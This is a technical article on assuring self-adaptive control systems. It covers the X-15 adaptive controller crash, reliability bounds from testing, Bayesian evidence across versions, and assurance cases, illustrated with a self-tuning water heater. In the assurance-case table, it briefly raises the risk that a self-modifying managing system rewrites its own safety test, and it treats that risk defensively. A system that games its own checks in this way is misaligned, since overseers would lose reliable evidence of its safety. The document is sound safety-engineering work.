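| 1 min 0 s | Arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams switches to manual control of the small rocket jets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 3 min 46 s | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft leaves the spin and dives upside down |
| 4 min 30 s | The adaptive controller enters a limit cycle |
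| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up |

The adaptive controller was supposed to be electrically isolated from the rest of the aircraft, but Thompson and Welsh report that the noise reached it. The noise repeatedly drove the gains below the critical value and slowed their recovery. The controller also used the gain to decide when to fire the steering jets, which worked only intermittently. Meanwhile, the aircraft's nose was drifting to the right. Adams seems to have read his main instrument as if it were in its normal mode when it was in a rarely used one, and he did not correct the drift. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet (70 kilometres) and nearly five times the speed of sound.

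Adams recovered from the spin, but then the opposite fault occurred. The controller saturated, and the tail surfaces swung back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after this oscillation began. Accounts differ slightly on the cause. NASA's 1971 report says the loss of damping and control let the aircraft's violent motions continue until they exceeded its structural limits. Barshi and colleagues blame the loads that the oscillating surfaces produced.

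#### What later analysis found

The aircraft already had something close to a fallback in its fixed-gain channels, which ran alongside the adaptive ones. According to NASA, their gains were high enough for satisfactory emergency control throughout the flight envelope. But because both sets ran together, the fixed channels only prevented the total gain from falling too low. Other circuits could disconnect the adaptive channels if a component failed, but the gain changer was responding as designed to misleading signals, so there was no component failure to detect.

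Barshi and colleagues conclude that the limit cycle would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the adaptive controller when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. He was under an extremely high workload. This is a strong argument for automatic switching. A monitor could have disconnected the adaptive channels whenever the tail surfaces stayed at maximum speed for more than a moment, whatever the cause. It is uncertain whether the aircraft could still have been saved at that point.

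The controller was one of several causes. Barshi and colleagues also fault managers for not requiring environmental tests of the wing-tip experiment, because nobody considered it critical to flight. People on the ground saw erratic data from the first minute of the disturbance but kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have been recovered if the ground controllers had aborted the mission then.

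An earlier study, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008), describes the failure differently. It simulated the accident by assuming that the electrical disturbance removed 80% of one tail surface's effectiveness. Rushby gives the same figure, but in the simulation it is an assumption, not a measurement from the flight. With that fault, the simulated MH-96 lost control, while a modern adaptive controller completed the manoeuvre. Dydek and colleagues conclude that the modern design would have made every X-15 flight safe, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin, and it tested a damaged control surface rather than noise in the gain changer.

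Their design does include a useful remedy for saturation. It calculates how much of the error comes from the actuators reaching their limits, and adapts only to the rest. The heater needs the same rule. If the element is already at full power and the water still takes 80 seconds to reach the setpoint, a managing system that raises the gains won't heat the water any faster, and will leave the heater more likely to overshoot when the flow drops.

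Adaptation had benefits despite the accident. Pilots rated the adaptive aircraft better than the others in thin air, and it damped oscillations much earlier during reentry. In 65 flights, only two lasting failures affected its performance. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, that uses ideas from the X-15.

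### Adaptations that keep undoing each other

Switching between settings can make a system unstable even if each setting is safe on its own. Suppose that changing the heater's preset can at worst triple the water's deviation from the setpoint, and that the deviation then halves every 10 seconds. If the managing system switches presets every 10 seconds, each cycle can multiply the deviation by up to 3 × ½ = 1.5. After ten cycles, a deviation of 0.1 °C could grow to almost 6 °C.

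A dwell time prevents this by requiring the system to keep each setting for a minimum period. The deviation shrinks over a full cycle if the dwell time T, in seconds, satisfies

3 × (½)^(T/10) < 1,

which means T must be more than about 16 seconds. With a dwell time of 20 seconds, each cycle multiplies the deviation by 0.75, so it dies away.

But a sudden drop in flow can make the water dangerous in 8 seconds, so the dwell time must never delay a switch to the fallback or to the most cautious preset. It should apply only to switches in the other direction. The heater also needs separate thresholds for leaving normal control and returning to it, a technique called hysteresis. The monitor might cut the power at 87 °C and restore normal control only after the water has stayed below 80 °C for a minute. If it restored control at 86.9 °C, the power could flick on and off every few seconds.

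A managing system can also cause oscillation by reacting again before its last change has taken effect. If the water takes a minute to respond to new gains and the system raises them every 10 seconds, it will make six increases before the first affects the water. A rate limit, such as one small change every two minutes, gives each change time to take effect. NASA's engineers used a similar remedy in the X-15, whose automatic trim system made the control stick wander slowly at high altitude. They reduced the wandering by slowing the trim actuator.

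The controller has to account for the limit. The X-15's tail surfaces also had a maximum speed, but the adaptive controller could request faster movement, and the resulting lag helped make the aircraft unstable. The rate limit should therefore apply to the changes that the heater's managing system requests. If another part silently delays those requests, the managing system will register its changes as having no effect and request larger ones.

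Separate control loops can also undo each other's work. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) discusses telephone networks in which one controller increases capacity while another reduces it to save energy. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they can make the service worse. If the heater had one loop that raised the gains for speed and another that lowered them to save power, a dwell time would slow the conflict without resolving it. Engineers would have to decide which goal takes priority, or let only one loop change the gains.

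### Integrity fences and safe-hold

Landauer warns that a bad model may also send enormous amounts of irrelevant or incorrect data to the rest of the system. He proposes putting "integrity fences" between models to check at run time that the data passing through are correct and that there is not too much of them. He says the fences, like a submarine's bulkheads, stay open in normal operation and close partly or completely when a subsystem fails or a threat appears.

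In the heater, a fence between the flow model and the planner might reject any flow outside 0 to 15 litres a minute, and any change too fast for the valve to produce. It could also limit the model to ten messages a second, so that a fault could not flood the planner and delay a real warning. If the fence closed, the planner would stop using the flow model and choose the most cautious preset.

A fence cannot catch a plausible-looking error without an independent source for comparison. For example, a temperature sensor that reads 3 °C low produces believable values at a normal rate, so the fence needs a second sensor or a calculation from the heating power and flow to detect the error. Closing a fence also removes information, so engineers have to test how the rest of the system behaves without that information. For failing hardware, Landauer wants the system to hold several models of partly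 degraded subsystems and choose the one that fits.

When the trouble is too widespread to isolate, the system can enter what Landauer calls safe-hold, shutting down most of its processes until conditions improve. The heater would turn off the element and stop adapting, but keep the monitor, the alarm and the audit trail running. Engineers have to specify how safe-hold ends. The heater might restart by itself after a brief power cut, but wait for a technician after its third emergency switch in an hour. A distant rover has no technician, so it needs a way to test its own parts and restart them one at a time, and enough stored energy to last until it can do so.

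### Returning to the last accepted version

The fallback first makes the machine safe, and rollback then restores a version that can do the job properly. The fallback has to act first because rollback is slow. Belter and Głąbowski describe mobile networks that undo a configuration after performance has already deteriorated. That may be acceptable for a slow connection, but waiting for bad results in a heater would mean the hot water had already been released. The heater's monitor should cut the power first, and the managing system can restore the old gains once the water has cooled.

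When the heater rolls back a change, it has to restore everything that belonged to the old version. If it restores the gains but keeps a self-model that learned from a faulty sensor, the managing system will probably propose the same bad gains again. The gate may accept them again, and the heater will then alternate between installing the change and undoing it. After a rollback, the system should therefore block the rejected version until engineers have found out why it passed.

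Some numbers need adjusting instead of restoring. For example, a PID controller sets a heater's power partly by multiplying the accumulated error by the gain I. If the accumulated error is 200 degree-seconds and the rejected version has an I of 0.02 kilowatts per degree-second, this term contributes 4 kilowatts. Restoring a version with an I of 0.05 would suddenly raise that to 10 kilowatts. The heater can avoid this jump by resetting the accumulated error to 80 degree-seconds, because 80 × 0.05 is also 4 kilowatts.

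Any old version, including the last accepted one, has to pass the current tests before the heater restores it. If it fails, the heater should stay on the fallback. The heater should also keep several older versions, including the factory version, in storage that the managing system can read but not alter. A slow fault such as a drifting sensor may have influenced the last ten accepted versions before anyone notices it, and restoring the most recent one would bring the fault back.

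## How much testing and operating experience is enough

Gates and fallbacks make failures rarer, but someone still has to estimate how often the system will fail. The most direct method is to run it and rule out the failure rates that don't fit its record.

### The basic bound

Suppose the heater's outflow becomes hazardous at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

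e^(−λn).

If the failure rate λ were 3/n per hour, the chance of no failures in n hours would be e⁻³, or about 5%. After n failure-free hours, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n per hour. The 95% describes the test, meaning that a heater with a higher rate would have passed it less than 5% of the time.

Testing or operating experience can confirm modest reliability targets. To show that a heater with a fixed design fails less than once in 1,000 years of use, engineers need 3,000 failure-free heater-years, which 1,000 heaters accumulate in three years. Demonstrating aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

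Two papers from 1993 established that testing alone cannot support claims of extremely low failure rates. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years for a failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years for the first one.

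Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for an observer with no other information, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To expect a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand, engineers must essentially have expected them before testing began.

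Finding and fixing bugs is not enough. Testing exposes the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it achieves less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the repair records of six experimental programs and estimated that exposing the last bug that had to be fixed would take at least 45,000 years of testing. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time.

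### What self-modification does to the count

A heater that installs new gains every week has run the current version for only 168 hours by the end of the week. That gives a bound on its failure rate of 3/168, or about 0.018 failures an hour, which is about three a week. At the start of the week, there is no operating evidence for the new version.

A fleet helps if its members are identical. A thousand copies running the same version accumulate 168,000 hours of operation in a week, which lowers the bound to about 0.000018 failures an hour, or about one failure in six years. But heaters that adapt separately soon have different gains, which leaves the manufacturer with 1,000 versions that have each run for 168 hours.

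The manufacturer could keep the heaters identical by pooling their data and sending every heater the same update, but a bad update would then reach every home at once. Trying each update on 50 heaters first would limit the harm, but a week of data from those heaters would support a bound no lower than 0.00036 an hour.

Adding up the hours from successive versions doesn't solve the problem either. A year of weekly versions without a failure gives 8,736 hours and an upper bound of 0.00034 failures an hour, but this bound applies to the average rate across all 52 versions. If the first 51 were perfect and the last one failed at 0.004 an hour, more than ten times the bound, the year would still have about an even chance of passing without a failure.

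Some authorities therefore discard old evidence after any change. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) reports that IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires tests of the same software version, and calls it doubtful that data from earlier versions can support claims about machine-learned components, because nobody can explain how those components work. Salako and colleagues find the IEC 61508 rule too strict because small changes can ruin a system's reliability but seldom do, so the old record is still relevant. It is hard to work out how much weight to give that record.

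### Carrying evidence to a new version

Engineers can do this with Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with test results. But they can rarely justify a whole distribution, and one chosen for mathematical convenience may contain unintended optimism.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only the few beliefs they can defend. It then calculates the worst result given by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

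Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied this to a new system that engineers think is better than the old one. They worked with the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. For the heater, this could be one setpoint change. Their calculation assumes that:

- both versions do the same job in the same environment
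- the tests are independent of one another and represent real use, and the new version passes them all
- engineers have a stated confidence that the old version's failure probability is below some limit
- they have a stated confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

Suppose engineers are 99% confident that the old gains fail in at most one setpoint change in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new gains are no worse. At worst, the 1% doubt and the 10% doubt do not overlap. There is then an 89% chance that both beliefs are true, and in the other 11% of cases the new gains might fail every time. Before any tests, the worst-case probability of failure is therefore

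0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111.

Testing reduces it quickly:

| Failure-free tests of the new version | Worst case if 90% confident it is no worse | Worst case if 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Ten passed tests are enough to make it implausible that the new version always fails. But the worst-case result never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new version passes, because the stated beliefs are consistent with the old version having a failure probability of exactly 0.001 and the new one being no better. Engineers need stronger evidence about the old version to get below 0.001. If they could also justify 50% confidence that the old version had no faults, 10,000 passed tests of the new version would reduce the worst-case result to 0.000037.

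Littlewood and colleagues show that using what engineers know about the old version as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even when the new version is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, this approach gives about 0.000009 after 100,000 clean tests, while the conservative result is 0.000026. The gap arises because an improvement on a bad system may still be moderately bad, and ruling out a moderately bad system takes many more clean tests than ruling out a terrible one.

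Engineers can use test results to assess reliability even if they doubt that the tests are statistically independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds that account for this doubt.

#### How confident can anyone be that a change is no worse?

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which anyone had quantified this belief. They think it is easiest to defend when the new system is the old one plus an extra safety check, although adding the check can itself introduce a design fault.

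The case is much weaker for new gains, which usually make the response faster but increase overshoot. Engineers may therefore have no reason to think the new version is even as safe as the old one. They would need separate evidence, such as a comparison of peak temperatures under the same conditions.

Doubt also accumulates with each change. If each weekly change independently has a 90% chance of leaving the system no worse than before, the chance that all 52 changes in a year do so is 0.9⁵², or about 0.4%. Raising the chance for each change to 99.9% would raise the chance for the whole year to about 95%. Later improvements could make up for an earlier mistake, but engineers cannot assume that the factory version's record still applies after the system has changed.

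A very long operating record in one place can be less useful as evidence of safety in another than a shorter record. Salako and colleagues considered a self-driving car that moves to a second city. Its makers are 90% confident that it causes at most one fatality per ten billion miles in each city, and 95% confident that it is no more dangerous in the second city than in the first. They want 95% confidence that its fatality rate in the second city is below one per 100 million miles. Experience in the first city can reduce the driving needed in the second, but under one version of these assumptions the benefit peaks at about 460 million miles and then declines.

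This happens because the makers have a 5% doubt about the second city but haven't said when it applies. In the worst case, it applies when the car is superb in the first city, and a better record there gives that case more weight. Engineers can remove the effect only with evidence about that case. Salako and colleagues warn them not to pick whichever assumption gives the most favourable answer.

### Treating each change as a trial

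Engineers can also test the process that produces new versions. Each change the gate accepts counts as one trial, which succeeds if the new version is safe. This suits systems that change often, because they provide more trials.

Littlewood and Strigini used the same idea to judge companies' methods of developing software. If n projects out of n have succeeded, and there is no other information, the probability that the next one succeeds is

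(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is 92%, and it takes 998 successes to reach 99.9%. No company completes that many similar projects, but 1,000 heaters that each change weekly produce 1,000 trials a week. Although separate adaptation makes it hard to accumulate operating hours on one version, it is an advantage here because each heater's changes count as separate trials.

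The 3/n rule applies to trials as well as hours. If 3,000 accepted changes include no unsafe ones, engineers can be 95% confident that the process produces fewer than one unsafe version in 1,000. If the heater also permanently withdraws a version after its first failure, each unsafe version can cause at most one failure. Weekly changes then lead to at most 0.001 failures a week from this source, or about 0.000006 an hour, which is 3,000 times lower than the bound from one heater's week of operation.

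Deciding whether a trial succeeded is the hard part. A week without failures is poor evidence of reliability, because a version that fails once in 1,000 hours has an 85% chance of getting through a week without failing. Engineers need an audit, a long test separate from the gate. The audit must be strict enough to support the claimed failure rate, because versions that pass can still fail occasionally. With ten setpoint changes a day, 0.000006 failures an hour is about one failure in 70,000 setpoint changes. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this takes about 210,000 simulated changes without a failure.

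If each simulation takes 0.12 seconds, one audit takes seven hours, and 3,000 audits would take 100 computers about nine days. If the simulator is accurate, the failures that safe versions might still cause and those from unsafe versions add up to roughly 0.000012 an hour.

#### What has to stay constant

The calculation treats every change as a draw from the same process, so several things must stay the same:

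- **How the system proposes changes.** A new language model, learning method or search procedure makes it a different process. A managing system that can rewrite its own way of generating changes, as the hyperagents did, may invalidate its record at any time.
- **The gate.** Even a stricter gate can raise the share of unsafe changes. If a gate accepts 98 safe changes and 2 unsafe ones, and a new version of it also rejects 50 of the safe ones, the unsafe share rises from 2% to 4%.
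- **The meaning of "safe".** Engineers cannot combine audits that used different temperature limits.
- **The conditions and starting points.** Adjusting factory gains in a mild summer may be much easier than making a fiftieth successive change in winter, with limescale on the element.

The trials must also be independent. A cold week could lead all 1,000 heaters to make nearly the same change, and those 1,000 changes would count as little more than one trial. Engineers who audit only some changes should choose them at random.

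Gradual learning is harder to handle because the managing system gets slightly better or worse with each change. Engineers can score recent changes separately, but this leaves fewer trials. Finding two unsafe changes in 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.2%. If engineers then repair the process, they are testing a new process and have to start counting trials again.

### Simulation, rare events and shifting conditions

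Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests. At 1,000 times real speed, 1,000 computers could simulate three billion hours of heating in about four months. Butler and Finelli note that a system that receives one input a day can also be tested much faster than real time, if each input takes only a tenth of a second to test. They add that flight controls gain nothing from this, because these systems handle ten or more inputs a second and testers also have to check every answer.

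But a simulator that leaves out limescale provides no evidence about the overshoots limescale causes, however long it runs. Engineers have to compare the simulator with real heaters, especially near the temperature limit, and the strength of their claim depends on how good that comparison is.

#### Testing rare conditions more often

Ordinary random tests mostly cover common conditions. If 5% of setpoint changes happen at slow flow, 3,000 random tests include only about 150 at slow flow. Engineers can instead run half the tests at slow flow, which gives 1,500.

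According to Salako and colleagues, such stress tests can support a claim about normal use if the dangerous types of demand are more frequent in the tests than in reality and the mix of cases within each type is the same. The system then fails at least as often in the tests as in normal use, so an upper bound on its failure rate in the tests also applies to normal use. This reasoning fails if engineers have misjudged which conditions are dangerous, or if the simulated slow flow is gentler than real slow flow.

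Analysis can let the same number of tests support a much stronger reliability claim. Suppose a proof shows that the heater cannot overshoot dangerously at ordinary flow. Engineers can then run all 3,000 tests at slow flow. If the heater passes every test, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 setpoint changes at slow flow. Since slow flow makes up 5% of use, the overall bound is 0.05 × 0.001, or one failure in 20,000 setpoint changes. Without the proof, 3,000 passed tests would support a bound of only one in 1,000.

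Separate bounds for each condition also let engineers recalculate the overall bound without new tests when the mix of conditions changes. If slow flow rises from 5% to 20% of use, the overall bound becomes one in 5,000. Engineers do need new tests if slow flow itself changes, for instance if the valves start to close faster than they did in the simulation.

#### Reusing a record from other conditions

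Sometimes engineers know only that the new conditions are probably easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. In winter, 14% of scenarios are difficult, compared with 9% in summer, so the paper assumes 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer.

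The assumptions include 80% confidence that the car's software fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the conservative confidence that it fails in less than one in 1,000 is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 90%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, even though the software is the same in both seasons. Changes to the software are left for future work, so these figures do not apply to a car that also modifies itself between seasons.

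A belief that new conditions are easier can also be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose designers reused a motion-sensing unit from Ariane 4. The unit had a good record in Ariane 4 but proved unsafe in Ariane 5.

### What design analysis adds

Testing measures how often a system fails, while design analysis can give engineers grounds to believe that it contains no relevant fault. Rushby combines the two in a formula for surviving n demands:

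probability of no failure = s + (1 − s)(1 − f)ⁿ,

where s is the engineers' confidence that the system is free of faults, and f is the chance that it fails on each demand if it does have one. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first never shrinks. If engineers are 90% confident that the design is fault-free, the probability of lifelong safe operation is at least 90%, however long the life. No feasible amount of testing could establish this alone.

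The analysis also lets engineers conclude more from each hour of testing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, engineers who are 95% confident that a system is fault-free can reasonably expect another 10n hours without failure after n hours without failure. Without that confidence, the chance of even another n hours without failure is only 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can yet be this confident in machine-learned components, because the components' inner workings are too opaque.

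For a self-modifying system, the most useful analysis is a proof that covers every permitted set of gains, because it still holds when the heater switches from one set to another. But the proof applies only to a mathematical description of the heater, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that no proof can show that this description matches the real machine.

A small doubt about a safety analysis can account for most of the total risk. In an example from Strigini (2025), 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, and the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces an accident risk of about one in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the 10%. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where assessments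 made before operation failed badly.

Engineers therefore get the most from analysis when they apply it to a small part that never changes. The heater's independent temperature monitor is a good candidate, because its evidence keeps accumulating while the gains change every week. If it cuts the power correctly in 3,000 realistic tests, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If bad gains call on it at most 0.000012 times an hour, the combined failure rate is about

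0.000012 × 0.001 = 0.000000012 an hour,

or 12 in a billion hours.

This multiplication is valid only if the monitor works as well on the overshoots that bad gains cause as it did in the tests. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because the same inputs were hard for all of them. A bimetallic switch is less likely than another program to share a weakness with the software that chooses the gains.

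## Writing the assurance case and keeping it valid

The estimate of 12 dangerous failures in a billion hours depends on an accurate simulator, an unchanging process for producing new gains, and a monitor that handles real overshoots as well as it handled the tests. An assurance case sets out such dependencies so that others can check them. When a system modifies itself, the case has to change too, because some of its evidence describes a configuration that the system may soon replace.

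### Claims, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that connects those facts to the claim. Engineers often draw the claims, arguments and evidence as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the most general claim at the top.

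*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of an assurance case for heating-system software. The top claim is that the software is safe at all times. Simulation results support a sub-claim about the control function, and test results support one about the monitoring function. A formal proof supports a third sub-claim, that the two functions are independent, which matters because one fault could otherwise disable both.

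A tidy tree can hide a bad argument, so engineers also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt it. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, use three kinds:

- A **rebutting** defeater attacks the claim: the heater is safe, *unless* someone shuts the outflow completely.
- An **undermining** defeater attacks the evidence: the water stayed below 90 °C in the tests, *but* the thermometer read 2 °C low.
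- An **undercutting** defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim: the tests show that the controller is safe, *unless* they used an earlier version of it.

Engineers must either refute each doubt about an assurance case or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk. Until they do, the case is incomplete under the rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025).

### A case for the neural controller

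The Type III water heater, which has a neural controller, is the hardest version to make an assurance case for. In practice, most of the case could rest on an independent temperature cut-off, but the example below omits the cut-off to show what the network would need without it.

The top claim might be that, with inflow between 2 °C and 25 °C and a flow of 3 to 12 litres a minute, the outflow exceeds 90 °C for more than 2 seconds at most once in 100,000 setpoint changes. The failure rate is an illustration. Five sub-claims support it:

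| Sub-claim | Evidence | When it enters the case | Doubt | Answer to the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The simulation test rejects almost all unsafe networks | Long audits of networks that passed | Before deployment | The simulator leaves out limescale | Compare it with heaters that have coated elements |
| 2. The managing system installs only networks that pass | Trials with deliberately unsafe networks | Before deployment | The managing system could rewrite the test | Keep the test where the managing system cannot write |
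| 3. Replacing one network with another is safe | Trials that interrupt the installation | Before deployment | A power cut could leave half a network in place | Keep the old network until the new copy is complete |
| 4. The network now running passed the current test | Test results with version numbers | At run time, after each change | The results may belong to an earlier network | Check that the version numbers match |
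| 5. The water stays clear of the limit in use | Temperature records | At run time, continuously | The thermometer may read low | Compare it with a second thermometer |

People write the first three rows, and the heater cannot edit them. The heater fills in the last two, but engineers decide beforehand what each entry must contain and what counts as a pass. When the heater replaces network 40 with network 41, it adds the new test results to row 4, and the argument around them stays the same.

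The top claim could be false even if rows 2 to 5 were all true. An unsafe network might pass the test and then run for months without meeting the condition that makes it overshoot. The top claim therefore depends mostly on row 1, where "almost all" needs a number from an audit that bounds the rate of unsafe changes. If engineers cannot supply that number, new entries in rows 4 and 5 will not make up for its absence.

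### ENTRUST

ENTRUST, the method that Calinescu and colleagues devised, was their answer to a gap in earlier research, which had produced evidence about parts of self-adaptive systems without an argument to join it together. The method has seven stages, the first five of them before the system starts adapting:

1. Engineers model the controller, and build incomplete models of the system and its surroundings. Quantities that nobody can know yet, such as a sensor's future failure rate, stay blank.
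2. A model checker examines the controller model. Nine general requirements apply to every system, for example that the controller never gets stuck and that it carries out every plan it makes.
3. Engineers take a reusable argument template and fill in whatever they can already support.
4. They assemble the controller. A tested program called a virtual machine runs the verified model directly, which avoids errors in translating the model into code.
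5. They install the system, preferably in a configuration known to be safe.
6. At run time, the controller measures the missing quantities, checks its options against the requirements and reconfigures the system if necessary.
7. It puts the results into the remaining gaps in the case, and stores that version of the case for operators and auditors.

The fourth stage resembles Landauer and Bellman's strict self-modelling design because the controller works by interpreting a model. But that model describes how the controller makes decisions, and the controller does not rewrite it.

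#### The underwater vehicle

Calinescu and colleagues first tried ENTRUST on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. For every 10 metres travelled, the vehicle had to take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. Among the options that met both requirements, it had to choose the one with the lowest weighted sum of energy use and travel time. If it found no suitable option within 2 seconds of a change, it had to stop.

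At the start, the vehicle used sensors 2 and 3 and travelled at 2.8 metres a second, so 10 metres took about 3.6 seconds. Each sensor took four measurements a second. Then sensor 3 slowed to one. Together, the two sensors could now take only

(4 + 1) × 3.57 ≈ 18

measurements in 10 metres, too few even if all of them were accurate. The researchers calculated that about 13 would be accurate enough.

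The controller checked 147 options, made up of seven combinations of sensors at 21 speeds. It chose sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres a second. Sensor 1 takes five measurements a second at 3 joules each, and sensor 2 takes four at 2.4 joules each. Over 10 metres, this gives about 28 measurements and uses

(5 × 3 + 4 × 2.4) × 3.125 ≈ 77 joules,

plus a little for switching sensors on and off. The model checker's results for this option then completed the assurance case. The proof that the vehicle would stop if it found no option was already there, because it did not depend on the state of the sensors.

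If the vehicle had kept its first configuration, its accurate measurements would have fallen to 7 per 10 metres when sensors 2 and 3 both slowed. In 120 more experiments, with three to six sensors and random energy use, the controller found a suitable option whenever one existed and stopped the vehicle when none did.

#### The currency-trading system

The second trial used a prototype of a real broker's currency-trading system. The system carries out six services, such as fetching market prices and placing orders, with a choice of two providers for each, giving 2⁶ = 64 combinations. When the reliability of one market-price provider fell from 0.976 to 0.9, the controller switched to the other, which had a reliability of 0.995 but charged twice as much. Keeping the first provider would have broken the requirement that at least 90% of runs succeed.

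| | Underwater vehicle | Currency trading |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirements | 20 accurate measurements and at most 120 joules per 10 metres | 90% of runs succeed; expected response within 5 seconds |
| Options | 147 | 64 |
| Action if no option is found in 2 seconds | Stop | Place no orders |
| Time to check all the options | Under 1.5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
| Time per option | Under 10 milliseconds | Under 30 milliseconds |

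Checking the controller before deployment took less than 12 minutes for each of the nine general requirements. The run-time check is harder to scale. With three providers for each service, the trading system would have 3⁶ = 729 options. At 30 milliseconds each, checking them would take about 22 seconds, and the system would stop placing orders after every change until the check finished. Calinescu and colleagues consider this version of ENTRUST suitable for up to hundreds of options. In related work, storing recent results and checking likely future options in advance often made choosing an option more than ten times faster.

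#### What the trials support

The trials are good evidence that a controller can choose a suitable configuration and document the choice within seconds, but weaker evidence about safety. Calinescu and colleagues injected all the changes artificially and judged the soundness of the resulting assurance cases themselves. They also assumed that the requirements were right and that the vehicle and trading software worked correctly apart from the changes. Diemert and Weber point out that both trials were mainly about reliability and performance.

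The fallback also has a gap, because at 5 metres a second, the highest speed considered, the vehicle could travel 10 metres before the 2-second limit stopped it. A survey would lose one stretch of data, but a delivery robot could reach the middle of a road.

### What has been built since

Later systems use the assurance case to control the machine as well as document it. Diemert and Weber describe AC-ROS, a framework for robots in which each piece of evidence in the case is a formula that the robot evaluates as it runs. If the results no longer support the top claim, the robot switches to another mode from a fixed list. The developers of AC-ROS demonstrated it on a small four-wheeled vehicle. Another group calculated the current confidence in the assurance case for a self-taxiing aircraft and used it to decide when to take emergency measures.

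*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that also covers software updates after deployment. Its example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The robot slows down above one radiation threshold and halts for retrieval above a higher one.

The framework attaches labels to the claims in the tree. A label can identify the monitor for an assumption, give the lowest acceptable confidence (0.95, for example), or estimate the work needed to replace the evidence. When a monitor detects a violation or confidence falls too low, the software would reopen the claim. After an update, engineers would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renew the evidence in an order based on the work required and its importance to safety.

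So far, the researchers have built only the part used before deployment. They used one model checker to show that the robot's safety controller cannot get stuck, and another to calculate probabilities, such as the chance of entering a forbidden area. A software tool reruns the second checker whenever an engineer saves a changed requirement, and rewrites that part of the case. Engineers still have to add the labels for run-time monitoring by hand, and no robot has yet reopened a claim.

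### Safety performance indicators

The fifth row of the heater's case needs a measurement that can show the claim is failing. A safety performance indicator provides this by tying a measured quantity and a threshold to a claim. A temperature record becomes an indicator only when somebody decides which temperatures would cast doubt on which claim.

For example, Diemert and Weber's rule resets the neural controller if the water spends more than 60 seconds in an hour within 5% of the 90 °C limit, that is, above 85.5 °C. This is a leading indicator, because it can give a warning before anyone is in danger. A lagging indicator, such as the number of times the water has become hazardous, counts failures that have already happened.

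The heater needs both. With a setpoint of 85 °C, ten mild overshoots of 7 seconds each would trigger the reset. But one large overshoot to 93 °C might keep the water above 85.5 °C for only ten seconds, far below the leading indicator's threshold, even though the water was hot enough to scald. The threshold also limits which setpoints people can use, because at 88 °C even a perfect controller would trigger a reset after about a minute.

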